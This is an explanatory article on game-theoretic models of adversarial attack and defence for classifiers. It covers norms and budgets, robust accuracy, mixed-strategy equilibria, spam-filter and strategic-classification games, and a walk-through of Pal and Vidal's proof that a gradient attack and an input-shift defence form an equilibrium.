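# Game-theoretic models of adversarial attack and defence, and the limits of their results for linear two-class classifiers

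## What does it mean to treat attack and defence as a game?

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes also depend on what others decide. Game-theoretic models of adversarial attack and defence apply it to classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as photographs or emails into classes. An attacker alters the inputs so that the classifier gets them wrong. A defender chooses the classifier, or processes the inputs before they reach it, so that it still gets them right. Researchers use these models to ask what each side should do and whether there is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing only its own.

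Spam filtering is a standard example. The filter's owner wants messages sorted correctly. *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Dasgupta and Collins, 2019) describes the spammer as adding, removing or altering words until the filter makes a mistake. Changes to images can be too small for a person to notice, and images have been the main test case for the past decade.

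### Scores, boundaries and budgets

Suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1. The classifier computes a score f(x) from the input x, which is a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses. The label is +1 if f(x) is positive and −1 if it is negative. The inputs with f(x) = 0 make up the decision boundary. In the simplest case the score is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, which means the classifier multiplies each entry of x by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. The boundary is then flat (a straight line if x has two entries, a plane if it has three), whereas the boundary of a neural network can bend.

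*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to force a machine learning system into an error. The attacker needs some limit, since anyone who can change a picture freely can replace it with a different one. The usual limit is a budget ε. The attacker adds a perturbation δ of size at most ε to a natural input x, and succeeds if the classifier mislabels x + δ. This assumes that such a small change doesn't alter the true class, so a new label must be a mistake.

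The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to the entries. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed inputs. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε may alter every pixel as long as none changes by more than ε.

The choice of norm can decide whether an attack succeeds. Suppose a linear score has weights 3 and 4, a point has a score of 6, and the attacker has a budget of 1. Under ℓ∞, the attacker lowers both entries by 1, which reduces the score by 7 and flips the label. Under ℓ2, the best attack lowers the entries by 0.6 and 0.8, which reduces the score by only 5, so the label does not change. Under ℓ1, the best attack lowers the entry with weight 4 by 1 and leaves the other alone, which reduces the score by 4.

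The ℓ∞ attacker becomes very strong when the input has hundreds of entries. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out that if a linear score has n weights of average size m, pushing every entry by ε in the harmful direction moves the score by εmn. This change grows with n even though no entry moves by more than ε. Their linear classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% after they shifted each pixel by a quarter of the scale from blank to full ink.

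A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, what the attacker may change and by how much, and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has complete knowledge of the classifier and its parameters, while a black-box attacker has none but may be able to query the classifier and see its answers. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, which allows a designer to hide a key but not the algorithm.

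A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly when nobody attacks, and its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected 98 classifiers trained to resist attacks on images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their clean accuracy averaged 87.49%. Their robust accuracy averaged 53.44% under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets the attacker change each colour value by up to eight steps on a 255-step scale. The most robust classifier had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. The best classifier without such training has a clean accuracy of 99.5%.

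Those robust figures come from AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks, and a different attack would give different figures. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tabulates results for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, under both AutoAttack and projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps and returns to the permitted region after each. For eleven of the classifiers, robust accuracy is between 2.3 and 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. One classifier leads another by 2.4 points under PGD but trails it by 0.7 under AutoAttack, although the test used 1,000 pictures, so the 0.7-point difference is seven pictures and too small to rely on. A defender would like to know the accuracy under the worst permitted perturbation of every input. Carlini and colleagues note that this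 is usually intractable to compute, so experimenters run the strongest attacks they have and report an upper estimate of that accuracy.

### Players, payoffs and a small example

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Here the players are the attacker and the defender. The attacker's strategy is usually a rule that assigns a perturbation to every input. The defender's strategies are more varied, and *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) sorts most defences into three families: training the classifier on attacked inputs, detecting and rejecting suspicious inputs, and "purifying" inputs to remove the perturbation.

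In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025), the defender's payoff is the accuracy on attacked inputs, and the attacker's payoff is one minus that accuracy. The game is called "zero-sum" because whatever one side gains, the other loses. The two payoffs add up to one rather than zero, but subtracting a constant doesn't change either side's preferences. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Pal and Vidal, 2020) instead gives the attacker +1 for each input whose label changes and −1 for each that keeps its label, with the signs reversed for the defender. A defender who keeps half of the labels intact therefore has an average payoff of zero.

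A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given strategy of the opponent. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A pure strategy is a single fixed choice, while a mixed strategy is a probability distribution from which the player's choice is drawn at random. According to *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), in an equilibrium of pure strategies no attack would fool the current classifier better, and the classifier would be optimal for the current attack.

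In this example, a defender has two defences and an attacker has two attacks. The numbers are invented, and each is the robust accuracy, in per cent, of one defence under one attack.

| | Attack A1 | Attack A2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defence D1 | 80 | 20 |
| Defence D2 | 30 | 70 |

This game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. If the defender uses D1, the attacker's best response is A2. The defender then does best to switch to D2, the attacker to A1, and the defender back to D1.

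A cautious defender can still choose the defence with the best worst case. D1 guarantees 20 and D2 guarantees 30, so the best guarantee from a pure strategy is 30, called the maximin. The attacker can reason the same way. The defender can reach 80 against A1 and 70 against A2, so the lowest limit the attacker can guarantee is 70, called the minimax. (Authors who count errors instead of correct answers swap "min" and "max".) Pure strategies leave the outcome between 30 and 70 undetermined.

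If the defender plays D1 with probability 0.4 and D2 with probability 0.6, the expected accuracy is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50 against A1 and 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 70 = 50 against A2. This raises the defender's guarantee from 30 to 50 using the same two defences. The attacker can choose A1 or A2 with equal probability. D1 then scores (80 + 20)/2 = 50 and D2 scores (30 + 70)/2 = 50, so the defender cannot do better than 50. The two guarantees are equal, so 50 is the value of the game. The two mixtures are a Nash equilibrium because, against either one, all the opponent's options give the same result.

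Every finite zero-sum game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and a computer can find one by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) applies this to real systems by choosing a list of current attacks and defences, making a table of the game between them, and solving it.

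### Four choices behind every result

The figure of 50 depends as much on the rules of that small game as on the defences in it, and the same is true of published results.

The value of a game depends on which moves the players are allowed. If the attacker gains a third attack that holds either defence to 40, the value falls to 40. If A2 is removed, the defender plays D1 and gets 80. The permitted moves differ a good deal between papers. Pal and Vidal keep the classifier fixed and let both sides add a vector of ℓ2 size at most ε to the input. The attacker may choose a different vector for each input, but the defender must use the same vector for all of them or draw one at random. Their reason is that a real defender receives the altered input and does not know the original or its label. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let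 the defender choose the classifier itself. In other work, described in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025), the attacker can tamper with the training data, which makes it a different game.

In a simultaneous game, neither player sees the other's choice before making their own. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a choice and a follower sees it before replying. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, give the spam filter as an example of a Stackelberg game, because the provider releases it with the email service and spammers then study it by sending it messages. Fenaux and colleagues treat white-box and black-box attacks as Stackelberg games with the defender as leader, because the attacker can react to the finished classifier. They treat transferred attacks, which the attacker crafts on a substitute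 model and then tries on the real one, as simultaneous games. Their measurements suggest that a defender can gain by keeping the defence secret. In the small table with pure strategies, a defender who must commit first gets 30 points, while one who moves second gets 70.

Mixing removes that difference, but only if the follower knows the odds and not the draw. Suppose the attacker can find out which defence the defender has drawn. The attacker then uses A2 against D1 and A1 against D2, and the 0.4 mixture yields 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 30 = 26. That is worse than playing D2 every time, so the best guarantee returns to 30 and randomising gains nothing. Whether a real defender can hide the draw is a practical question. Carlini and colleagues accept randomness that the defender draws afresh for each input as a fair secret, provided that the attacker knows its distribution. They reject a single random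 vector that the defender picks once and adds to every output, because an attacker can recover it by comparing observed outputs with expected ones.

The choice of payoff matters just as much. Robust accuracy assumes that every input is attacked. Suppose instead that only one input in ten is attacked, and that clean accuracy is 96% for D1 and 86% for D2. Overall accuracy against one attack is then 94.4% for D1 and 80.4% for D2. Against the other attack, it is 88.4% for D1 and 84.4% for D2. The defender has no reason to mix the two, because D1 is better against both attacks.

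Dasgupta and Collins report a related objection from Michael Brückner and colleagues, who consider the zero-sum assumption too pessimistic because the defender's loss need not equal the attacker's gain. A spammer spends effort on each disguise, and gains nothing from a message so garbled that nobody buys anything, even if it gets through. Zhou and colleagues add that a defender who prepares for the most severe attack loses accuracy when the real attacks are mild. Without the zero-sum assumption, however, the minimax theorem, which makes the two guarantees equal, no longer holds in general, and the game becomes harder to solve.

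The last question is whether the players may randomise, which accounted for the whole difference between 30 and 50 in the table. Meunier and colleagues give an example in which the payoffs come from an actual classification problem. Half of the data sit at 0 on a line and have the label −1. A quarter sit at −1 and a quarter at +1, all with the label +1. The attacker may move any point by at most 1. The defender has two classifiers. One answers "+1" only to the left of −1/2, and the other only to the right of +1/2. Each is wrong on a quarter of the data without an attack and on all of it under attack, because the attacker moves the outer points to 0 and moves the points at 0 to whichever side the classifier gets wrong.

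If the defender picks between the two classifiers with a fair coin, the attacker has to guess which way to move the points at 0 and is wrong half of the time, so the error falls from 100% to 75%. The attacker also has to choose at random. If it always moved those points to the right, the defender could always use the left-hand classifier and reduce the error to 50%. When both sides choose with a fair coin, neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

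Meunier and colleagues observe that when the defender has already committed to known probabilities, the attacker always has a deterministic best response. Randomising can help the attacker only if the defender might still react. So a theorem about a randomising defender and a deterministic attacker may be fully general when the defender moves first, but may leave out relevant randomised attacks when the players move simultaneously.

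### Why an equilibrium would matter

The history of the field closely resembles the loop in the pure-strategy table. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness, describes part of it. Researchers answered single-step gradient attacks with adversarial training, or training on attacked inputs. Attackers moved to several steps, defenders answered with defensive distillation, and attackers broke that as well. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that other researchers soon show that most published defences are wrong. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, still described the robustness of machine vision to such attacks as a largely unsolved problem.

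Testing alone cannot show when the cycle of new attacks and defences will end. A defence that has survived every attack so far may fail against the next one. The usual remedy is to test it with an adaptive attack, designed against that particular defence, but the strength of this test depends on the designer's skill. An equilibrium of a zero-sum game would guarantee a defender who plays the equilibrium strategy at least the value of the game against every attack the rules allow, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. The attacker's equilibrium strategy would ensure that no permitted defence could guarantee more, so researchers could stop looking for a better one or consider changing the rules.

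It would not make the defence good, since the equilibrium defender in the small table is still wrong half the time. It also would not cover an attacker who steps outside the threat model, for example by rotating the picture when the model allows only small changes to pixels.

The loop may continue because nobody has found a stable pair of attack and defence, or because, as with D1 and D2, no stable pair of pure strategies exists. In the second case, a defender who keeps proposing one fixed defence after another will repeat the loop indefinitely. Pal and Vidal looked for conditions under which neither side can improve. They proved that a one-step gradient attack and a defence that adds well-chosen vectors to the input form an equilibrium for a two-class classifier whose boundary is flat within reach of the players' combined perturbations around each data point.

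## Why did the early games assume linear two-class classifiers?

Pal and Vidal's assumption of a flat boundary between two classes was familiar by 2020. Researchers had been building games around it since 2004, mostly for spam filters and intrusion detectors. Two classes needed no justification in those problems, because a message is either spam or not, and a connection to a server is either an attack or ordinary traffic. The attacker only wants to get something malicious labelled as innocent, so if positive scores mean spam, a spammer only has to lower one score.

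The early games assumed a linear score partly because the common filters of the time were linear, but mainly because a linear score lets researchers calculate what each player should do.

### A spammer who pays for each change

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) started from naive Bayes, which was then the standard spam filter. Naive Bayes treats the words in a message as independent clues. It gives each word a number, the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, and adds the numbers up. If "free" is eight times as common in spam and "syntax" is eight times as common in legitimate mail, the two cancel out. If x has one yes-or-no entry per word, the total is a linear score w·x + b.

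The defender in this game gains 1 for every message sorted correctly and loses 1 for every spam message let through. Blocking a legitimate message loses the defender 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the experiment. The attacker gains 20 for each spam message that gets through and loses points for every change, 1 per added word in the simplest version. The game is not zero-sum. An attacker who has to add 19 words gains 1 instead of 20, but the defender loses as much as if the message had got through unchanged.

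The defender first trains a filter as if nobody were attacking. The attacker plays a best response to that filter, and the defender then plays a best response to the attacker. Because the score is a sum, each change to a message has a fixed effect on it, whatever else the attacker changes. Each change also carries a penalty, so the attacker looks for the set of changes with the smallest total penalty whose effects add up to enough to get past the filter. When all words carry the same penalty, the attacker adds the most innocent-looking words first. When penalties differ, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast method for every case, but Dalvi and colleagues solve it to any desired precision by rounding the effects to a grid. The defender responds by calculating, for each incoming message, how likely it is that this attacker produced it by disguising some other message.

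They tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after the attacker had added words. The defender's adjusted filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the attacker could only replace words with synonyms, naive Bayes missed 408 and the adjusted filter missed 164. The test favoured the defender, because the attacker was exactly the one the defender had modelled and did not know that the filter had changed.

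When the spammer and the filter kept taking turns, neither settled on a fixed strategy. The spammer added words that looked innocent, the retrained filter learned that those words now appeared in spam, and the spammer dropped them. The words then looked innocent again, so the filter's performance alternated between two levels.

Dalvi and colleagues stated one equilibrium theorem. If every change either costs one unit or is impossible, a Nash equilibrium always exists, and a computer can find it in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. They left out the proof for lack of space. Finding the equilibrium requires the exact probability of every message. They considered the general problem intractable because there are too many classifiers. With n yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ possible messages, and a classifier may label each one either way. Five features give 32 messages and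 about 4.3 billion classifiers, whereas a linear classifier on five features is defined by six numbers.

### What a linear score makes computable

Suppose that the attacker has a budget ε instead of a price list. Take a point x with label +1. After the attacker adds δ, its score is

w·(x + δ) + b = (w·x + b) + w·δ.

The attacker controls only the last term, which does not contain x. The same perturbation is therefore best against every point with label +1, and its opposite is best against every point with label −1. The largest drop in score is ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\*, the dual norm of w, is the largest value of w·u when u has size at most 1.

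In the earlier example, with weights 3 and 4 and a budget of 1, the drops were 7, 5 and 4 under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1. These are the dual norms of w, which are the sum of the absolute weights, the ordinary length of w, and the largest absolute weight. The ℓ2 case follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ ≥ −‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ points directly against w.

A point with label y therefore keeps its label under every permitted attack if y(w·x + b) is greater than ε‖w‖\*. Checking this inequality doesn't require a search for the worst attack, so there is no risk of missing a stronger one.

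The defender benefits as well. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)), added up over the training points, usually with a penalty on large weights. The loss is zero for points that are on the correct side with a score of at least 1 in size, and it grows steadily for the others. Under the worst attack, the loss on a point becomes

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖\*).

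This function is convex in w and b, because its first part is linear, every norm is convex, and taking the maximum with zero preserves convexity. Every local minimum of a convex function is global, so a standard solver can find the best linear classifier against the worst attack. Later work on linear games of adversarial training uses the same loss.

For example, take the point (2, 1, 1) with label +1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.8. Classifier A has weights (1, 1, 1), classifier B has weights (2, 0, 0), and both have b = −2. Without an attacker, both give the point a score of 2 and a hinge loss of zero. The attacker can lower A's score by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, to −0.4, which flips the predicted label. The attacker can lower B's score by only 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, to 0.4, so the predicted label stays the same. The losses under attack are 1.4 for A and 0.6 for B. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.8, A does better than B,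 because A's score falls only to about 0.61 while B's still falls to 0.4.

Linearity helps in two ways. First, the defender's problem is convex because the score is linear in the weights. It would stay convex for any set of permitted attacks, since the maximum of convex functions is convex. Second, the worst attack has a formula because the score is linear in the input. If the score is nonlinear in the input, the defender's problem may still be convex, but the defender may have no way to evaluate it.

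*Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2012) presents support vector machines designed to resist two kinds of attacker. The "free-range" attacker can corrupt the data arbitrarily, while the other faces penalties that rule out unrealistic changes. In both cases the defender assumes that the attacker will make the classifier's hinge loss as high as possible, and chooses the classifier for which that maximum is lowest. This is a zero-sum game in which the defender commits first.

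A linear score also makes the attacker's work easier. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected that earlier models unrealistically gave the attacker perfect knowledge of the classifier. They gave efficient methods for learning enough about a linear classifier to attack it, and demonstrated them on spam data.

### Senders who are not simply enemies

The convex problem above depends on the zero-sum assumption, under which the attacker's best attack is also the defender's worst case. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) dropped that assumption as too pessimistic for email. Their two players are a filter and a single "data generator" that stands for everyone who sends mail, honest or not. Senders want their messages delivered, and the filter's owner wants only the legitimate ones delivered, so the players' interests conflict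 over spam but agree on legitimate mail.

Both players move simultaneously. The defender chooses the weights w of a score that is linear in a list of features. Its loss combines a term for misclassified messages with a penalty for large weights. The senders choose a new position in feature space for every message in the training sample. Their loss combines a term for messages that score as spam with a penalty for the squared distance they moved each message. The parameters ρ₋ and ρ₊ set the strength of the defender's and the senders' penalties, respectively.

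Brückner and colleagues prove that this game has at least one equilibrium in pure strategies if the losses are convex and smooth, the penalties are strongly convex, and the players choose from bounded convex sets. The proof uses the fact that the score of a moved message, w times its new position, is linear in w when the position is fixed and linear in the position when w is fixed. Each player therefore minimises a function that is convex in that player's own choice, and a standard theorem of game theory guarantees an equilibrium. The earlier table with two defences and two attacks had no such equilibrium because its players had to choose between separate options, whereas these players can adjust gradually.

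The players also need the equilibrium to be unique. If there are two and each player prepares for a different one, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, had already published conditions for uniqueness, but Kanzow found a flaw in the proof. It had treated a sum of two matrices as well-behaved because each of them was, which does not follow. The 2012 theorem replaces it and asks for more than existence does:

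- The two players' losses must have the same curvature at every score.
- The product ρ₋ρ₊ must exceed a bound. For logistic loss with all messages weighted equally, it is enough that ρ₋ρ₊ is at least 1, so if senders can change their messages cheaply, the defender has to keep the weights small.
- Either both players give each message the same importance, or the cost of altering one message does not depend on what happens to the others.

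Brückner and colleagues call the first condition a crucial restriction. The second does not seem to need to hold exactly. In their tests, the algorithms always reached the same equilibrium when the bound held and when it was violated by a factor of up to four. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

They then compared the equilibrium filter with ordinary logistic regression, using the F-measure, which combines the share of flagged messages that really are spam with the share of spam that the filter flags. On mail from an email provider, the equilibrium filter scored 0.925 and logistic regression 0.912 when the senders played their equilibrium strategy, but the scores were 0.924 and 0.957 when the senders changed nothing. A defender would need to be fairly sure of facing an active attacker to prefer the equilibrium filter on this mail. The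 tradeoff was much better on a collection of mailing-list messages, where the equilibrium filter gained 0.018 under attack and lost 0.003 without one.

Nobody knows whether real spammers play an equilibrium, so the researchers also trained filters on old mail and tested them on newer mail in date order. Across 20 periods in each of four mail collections, the equilibrium version of the support vector machine did significantly better than the ordinary one in 65 comparisons and significantly worse in two. It also did significantly better in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in three against a worst-case filter, which assumes that the attacker deletes up to 25 words from each spam message. That supports the complaint about pessimism, although the worst-case filter also differs in allowing only deletions. The better results took up to 150 times as much computing time, and the advantage shrank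 as the training set grew.

Later work on randomised prediction games lets both players in this model use mixed strategies.

### Letting the filter move first

In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) kept the same players and costs but made the defender commit first, as in the earlier example of spammers who probe a released filter. Their main theorem shows that, in the senders' best response, each message moves in feature space either along w or directly against it, because movement perpendicular to w would add to the sender's cost without changing the score. Even if a message has thousands of features, the response to a given filter can therefore be described by one number per message, the distance it moves.

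This is the same direction as in the ℓ2 formula, with a penalty in place of a budget. But the defender's problem does not become convex. The senders minimise their own costs rather than maximise the defender's, so the argument about the maximum of convex functions no longer applies. Brückner and Scheffer use a standard solver that finds a locally optimal filter, so a better one may exist. Two-level problems of this kind are NP-hard even when every part is linear.

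There is one version for which researchers can find the global optimum. It uses squared loss for both players and is the subject of Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*. The defender wants the predicted score w·x to be close to the true value y, and the attacker wants it to be close to some other value z. After seeing w, the attacker moves x to a new position x̂ that minimises (w·x̂ − z)² + γ‖x̂ − x‖₂², where γ is the price of moving. Since x̂ must lie along w from x, this is a problem in one variable, and solving it gives a new score of

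(γ(w·x) + ‖w‖₂² z) / (γ + ‖w‖₂²).

The result is a weighted average of the honest score and the one the attacker wants. Suppose the honest score is 10, the attacker wants 0 and γ is 4. The attacker lowers the score to 8 if w has length 1, and to 5 if w has length 2 and gives the same honest score. Larger weights let the attacker move the score further, as in the dual-norm formula.

The defender still has to minimise an expression with w in both the numerator and the denominator. According to Wei and colleagues, earlier researchers first rewrote the problem exactly as a convex programme, which gives the global optimum but becomes slow when there are many features. A later change of variables turned it into an ordinary least-squares problem whose solution must lie on a sphere of radius 1. Wei and colleagues solve this version by alternating between solving a system of linear equations and projecting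 the result back onto the sphere. The equations have the same matrix every time, so the computer only has to factorise it once. They report accuracy similar to that of existing solvers in much less time.

Their claim of global optimality is less secure. They prove that their method's limit points satisfy the first-order conditions for an optimum, and infer from a duality theorem that any such point is globally optimal. This inference does not hold on a sphere. For example, if the task is to find the point on a circle closest to a given point inside it, both the nearest and the farthest point satisfy the first-order conditions. The method may well find the global optimum in practice, but the slower convex programmes provide stronger support for exact solutions.

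Even the exact solutions apply only to a narrow game. The predictor is linear, the loss is squared error on a real number rather than a count of wrong labels, and the defender must know both γ and the value the attacker wants for each data point. The attacker can also move to any position, which does not suit a filter that records whether each word is present. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) make this objection to Brückner and Scheffer's games, which assume unrestricted features and place strong restrictions on the losses and on the cost of evasion.

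### When a threshold is the best classifier anyway

In two models, the defender may choose any classifier, but a threshold on a single number does as well as any other. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) studies people who change their own data to get a favourable decision, such as loan applicants. The defender publishes a classifier, and each applicant then decides whether to change their data from x to x′. The applicant receives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, minus the cost of the change. The defender wants each decision to match the correct label for the applicant's original data.

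The main condition is that the cost is separable, meaning it has the form max(0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)), where c₂ depends only on the destination and c₁ only on the starting point. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so an applicant will bear any cost below 2 to get it. Someone who starts at x can therefore reach any accepted point whose c₂ is below c₁(x) + 2. Only the accepted point with the lowest c₂ matters, since anyone who can reach some accepted point can reach that one. So any published classifier, however complicated, ends up accepting everyone whose c₁ is above a certain level. The defender may as well publish a threshold on c₂ and choose the best level from data.

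Suppose acceptance is worth 2 to a loan applicant, and raising a credit score costs 0.1 per point. Applicants will then raise their scores by up to 20 points, so a bank that wants to accept people with honest scores above 600 should require 620. If there are several features and each has a fixed cost per unit, the threshold becomes a flat boundary whose direction depends on those costs. Hardt and colleagues give efficient learning methods for separable costs and certain generalisations of them. For arbitrary costs, they prove that even finding a classifier close to the best one is NP-hard.

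Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, derive thresholds from a game with simultaneous moves. The defender observes a pattern of behaviour that comes from an attacker with probability p and otherwise from an ordinary user, who behaves at random with known odds. Each pattern brings the attacker a known reward, and detection reduces the attacker's payoff by a fixed amount. The defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's, minus a penalty for false alarms. This penalty makes the game non-zero-sum, but the attacker's choice has no effect on false alarms, so adding the penalty to the attacker's payoff would make the game zero-sum without changing either player's preferred strategies.

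They prove that every equilibrium has a counterpart with the same payoffs in which the defender uses only classifiers that flag every pattern whose reward to the attacker is at or above some threshold. With ten patterns, this reduces the defender's options from 1,024 classifiers to 11. In most cases the defender has to choose the threshold at random, because an attacker who could predict it would stay just below it.

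Suppose there are two patterns, with rewards of 1 and 3, and the attacker loses 4 if detected. The attacker will use both patterns only if they have the same expected payoff. They do if the defender never flags the first and flags the second with probability 0.5, which reduces the second's expected payoff to 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. The attacker uses the second pattern just often enough that the defender's gain from flagging it equals the loss from false alarms. The attacker can use that pattern more often when ordinary users show it more often, so among the patterns with the highest rewards, the attacker ends up imitating ordinary users.

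The theorem depends on the attacker keeping the reward even after detection. Dritsoula and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for a malicious app that has already collected data by the time an app store removes it. They say it does not fit spam filtering, because the user never sees a blocked message and the spammer earns nothing from it.

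## How is the equilibrium between a gradient attack and a smoothing defence proved?

Pal and Vidal keep the classifier fixed and let both players add vectors to its inputs, whereas in the games above the defender chose the classifier. They first work out which of the defender's vectors protect a given data point. They then show that one attack is best whatever the defender does, and find the defender's best response to that attack.

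### The rules

The classifier has a score f, and the label of a natural input x is the sign of f(x). Pal and Vidal treat this as the true label, so the classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs. The attacker chooses a vector a(x) for each x. The defender chooses a single vector v, the shift, and adds it to every input. Both vectors have an ℓ2 norm of at most ε, and the classifier receives x + a(x) + v.

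The payoff depends on a linear approximation of f around x,

f_L(x′) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·(x′ − x),

where the gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the score rises with each entry of x. The attacker gets +1 if f_L(x + a(x) + v) has a different sign from f(x), and −1 otherwise. The defender gets the opposite. Together the two vectors can move a point by up to 2ε, so the payoff describes the real classifier if its boundary is flat within 2ε of every data point. Whether neural networks meet this condition is disputed, but the theorem itself is about the linear approximations.

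The players move simultaneously and may randomise. Each knows the classifier, the distribution of the data and the other's strategy, but not the result of the other's random draw. Payoffs are averages over the data and the draws, so if a share q of the inputs keep their labels, the attacker's payoff is 1 − 2q.

Adding v to every input has the same effect as shifting the decision boundary by −v. With a linear score, w·(x + v) + b equals w·x + (b + w·v), so the defender changes only the constant b, as the bank in the earlier example did when it raised its cut-off from 600 to 620. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, could not imagine a practical situation in which both sides may only alter the input, and thought the defender should also be able to change the classifier's weights. The rule is less odd than it sounds, because shifting every input in effect gives the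 defender a different classifier, though the defender can only move the boundary and cannot turn or bend it.

### Which shifts protect a given point?

Take a point x with label y, which is +1 or −1. It keeps its label if y times its final score is positive. That product is

|f(x)| + y∇f(x)·v + y∇f(x)·a(x).

The attacker controls only the last term. As with the ℓ2 attacks on linear scores above, the lowest value the attacker can give it is −ε‖∇f(x)‖, where ‖·‖ is the ℓ2 norm. The robust set R(x) contains the shifts that keep x correctly classified whatever the attacker adds, so

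R(x) = {v : ‖v‖ ≤ ε and y(f(x) + ∇f(x)·v) − ε‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ 0}.

This is Lemma 1. The first condition restricts the points to a ball of radius ε, and the second restricts them to a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat surface.

Dividing the formula by ‖∇f(x)‖ gives a condition on distances. The distance from x to the flat boundary, plus the distance the shift moves x away from it, must be at least ε. A point at distance 2ε or more is safe under every permitted shift, because even a full-length shift towards the boundary leaves it at least ε away. A point between ε and 2ε away is safe if the defender does nothing, but some shifts would make it unsafe. A point closer than ε is safe only if the shift moves it far enough from the boundary, and the closer it is, the fewer shifts do so.

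The robust set is never empty, because a shift of length ε directly away from the boundary exactly cancels the worst attack.

Because the formula uses "≥", a point that ends up exactly on the boundary counts as safe. But a score of zero has neither sign, so under the payoff rule that point would count as a win for the attacker. A slightly longer shift usually avoids the problem.

If x + v is on the correct side and at least ε from the boundary, no attack can move it across, whatever the boundary's shape. Pal and Vidal need a flat boundary only for the converse, that an attacker can always succeed against a point closer than ε by moving in the direction calculated at x. If the boundary bends, the nearest part of it may lie in one direction from x and in another from x + v, so the attacker may have to know v to choose the right direction.

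### Why one attack is best against every defence

The Fast Gradient Method (FGM) adds

a(x) = −εy∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖.

The gradient attack moves the point by the full budget straight towards the linearised boundary. It is the ℓ2 counterpart of the attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on handwritten digits.

Lemma 2 states that FGM is a best response to every defence, including randomised ones. To prove it, fix a point x and a shift v. If v is in R(x), every attack fails and pays −1, so FGM does as well as any other. If v is not in R(x), at least one attack succeeds. FGM lowers the score in the harmful direction by at least as much as that attack does, so it also succeeds and pays +1. FGM is thus at least as good as any alternative for every combination of x and v, and it stays at least as good when we average over the data and over any odds the defender may use. (One line of the published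 proof swaps the two payoffs, but the following line has them the right way round.)

The shift v does not appear in the formula for FGM, so the attacker doesn't need to know it or respond to it. This prevents the cycle in the two-by-two table, where the attacker kept changing attacks because each defence had a different weakness. Having only two classes also matters, because the attacker has only one wrong label to aim for.

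A NeurIPS reviewer reasonably found the lemma unsurprising, since FGM was designed as the best attack on a linear score. The proof adds only that the defender's shift contributes a separate term to the score and so cannot change which attack is best. This settles the attacker's move and leaves only an optimisation problem for the defender.

### The defender's best shift

Against FGM, a shift v preserves the labels of exactly those points whose robust sets contain it. Let φ(v) be their share of the data:

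φ(v) = Pr[v ∈ R(X)],

where X is a random data point. The defender gets +1 on this share and −1 on the rest, which makes 2φ(v) − 1. A defender who draws the shift at random gets the average of 2φ(v) − 1 over the possible draws, and an average cannot exceed the largest value. The defender should therefore use only shifts that maximise φ. If v\* is one of these, the best possible payoff is 2φ(v\*) − 1.

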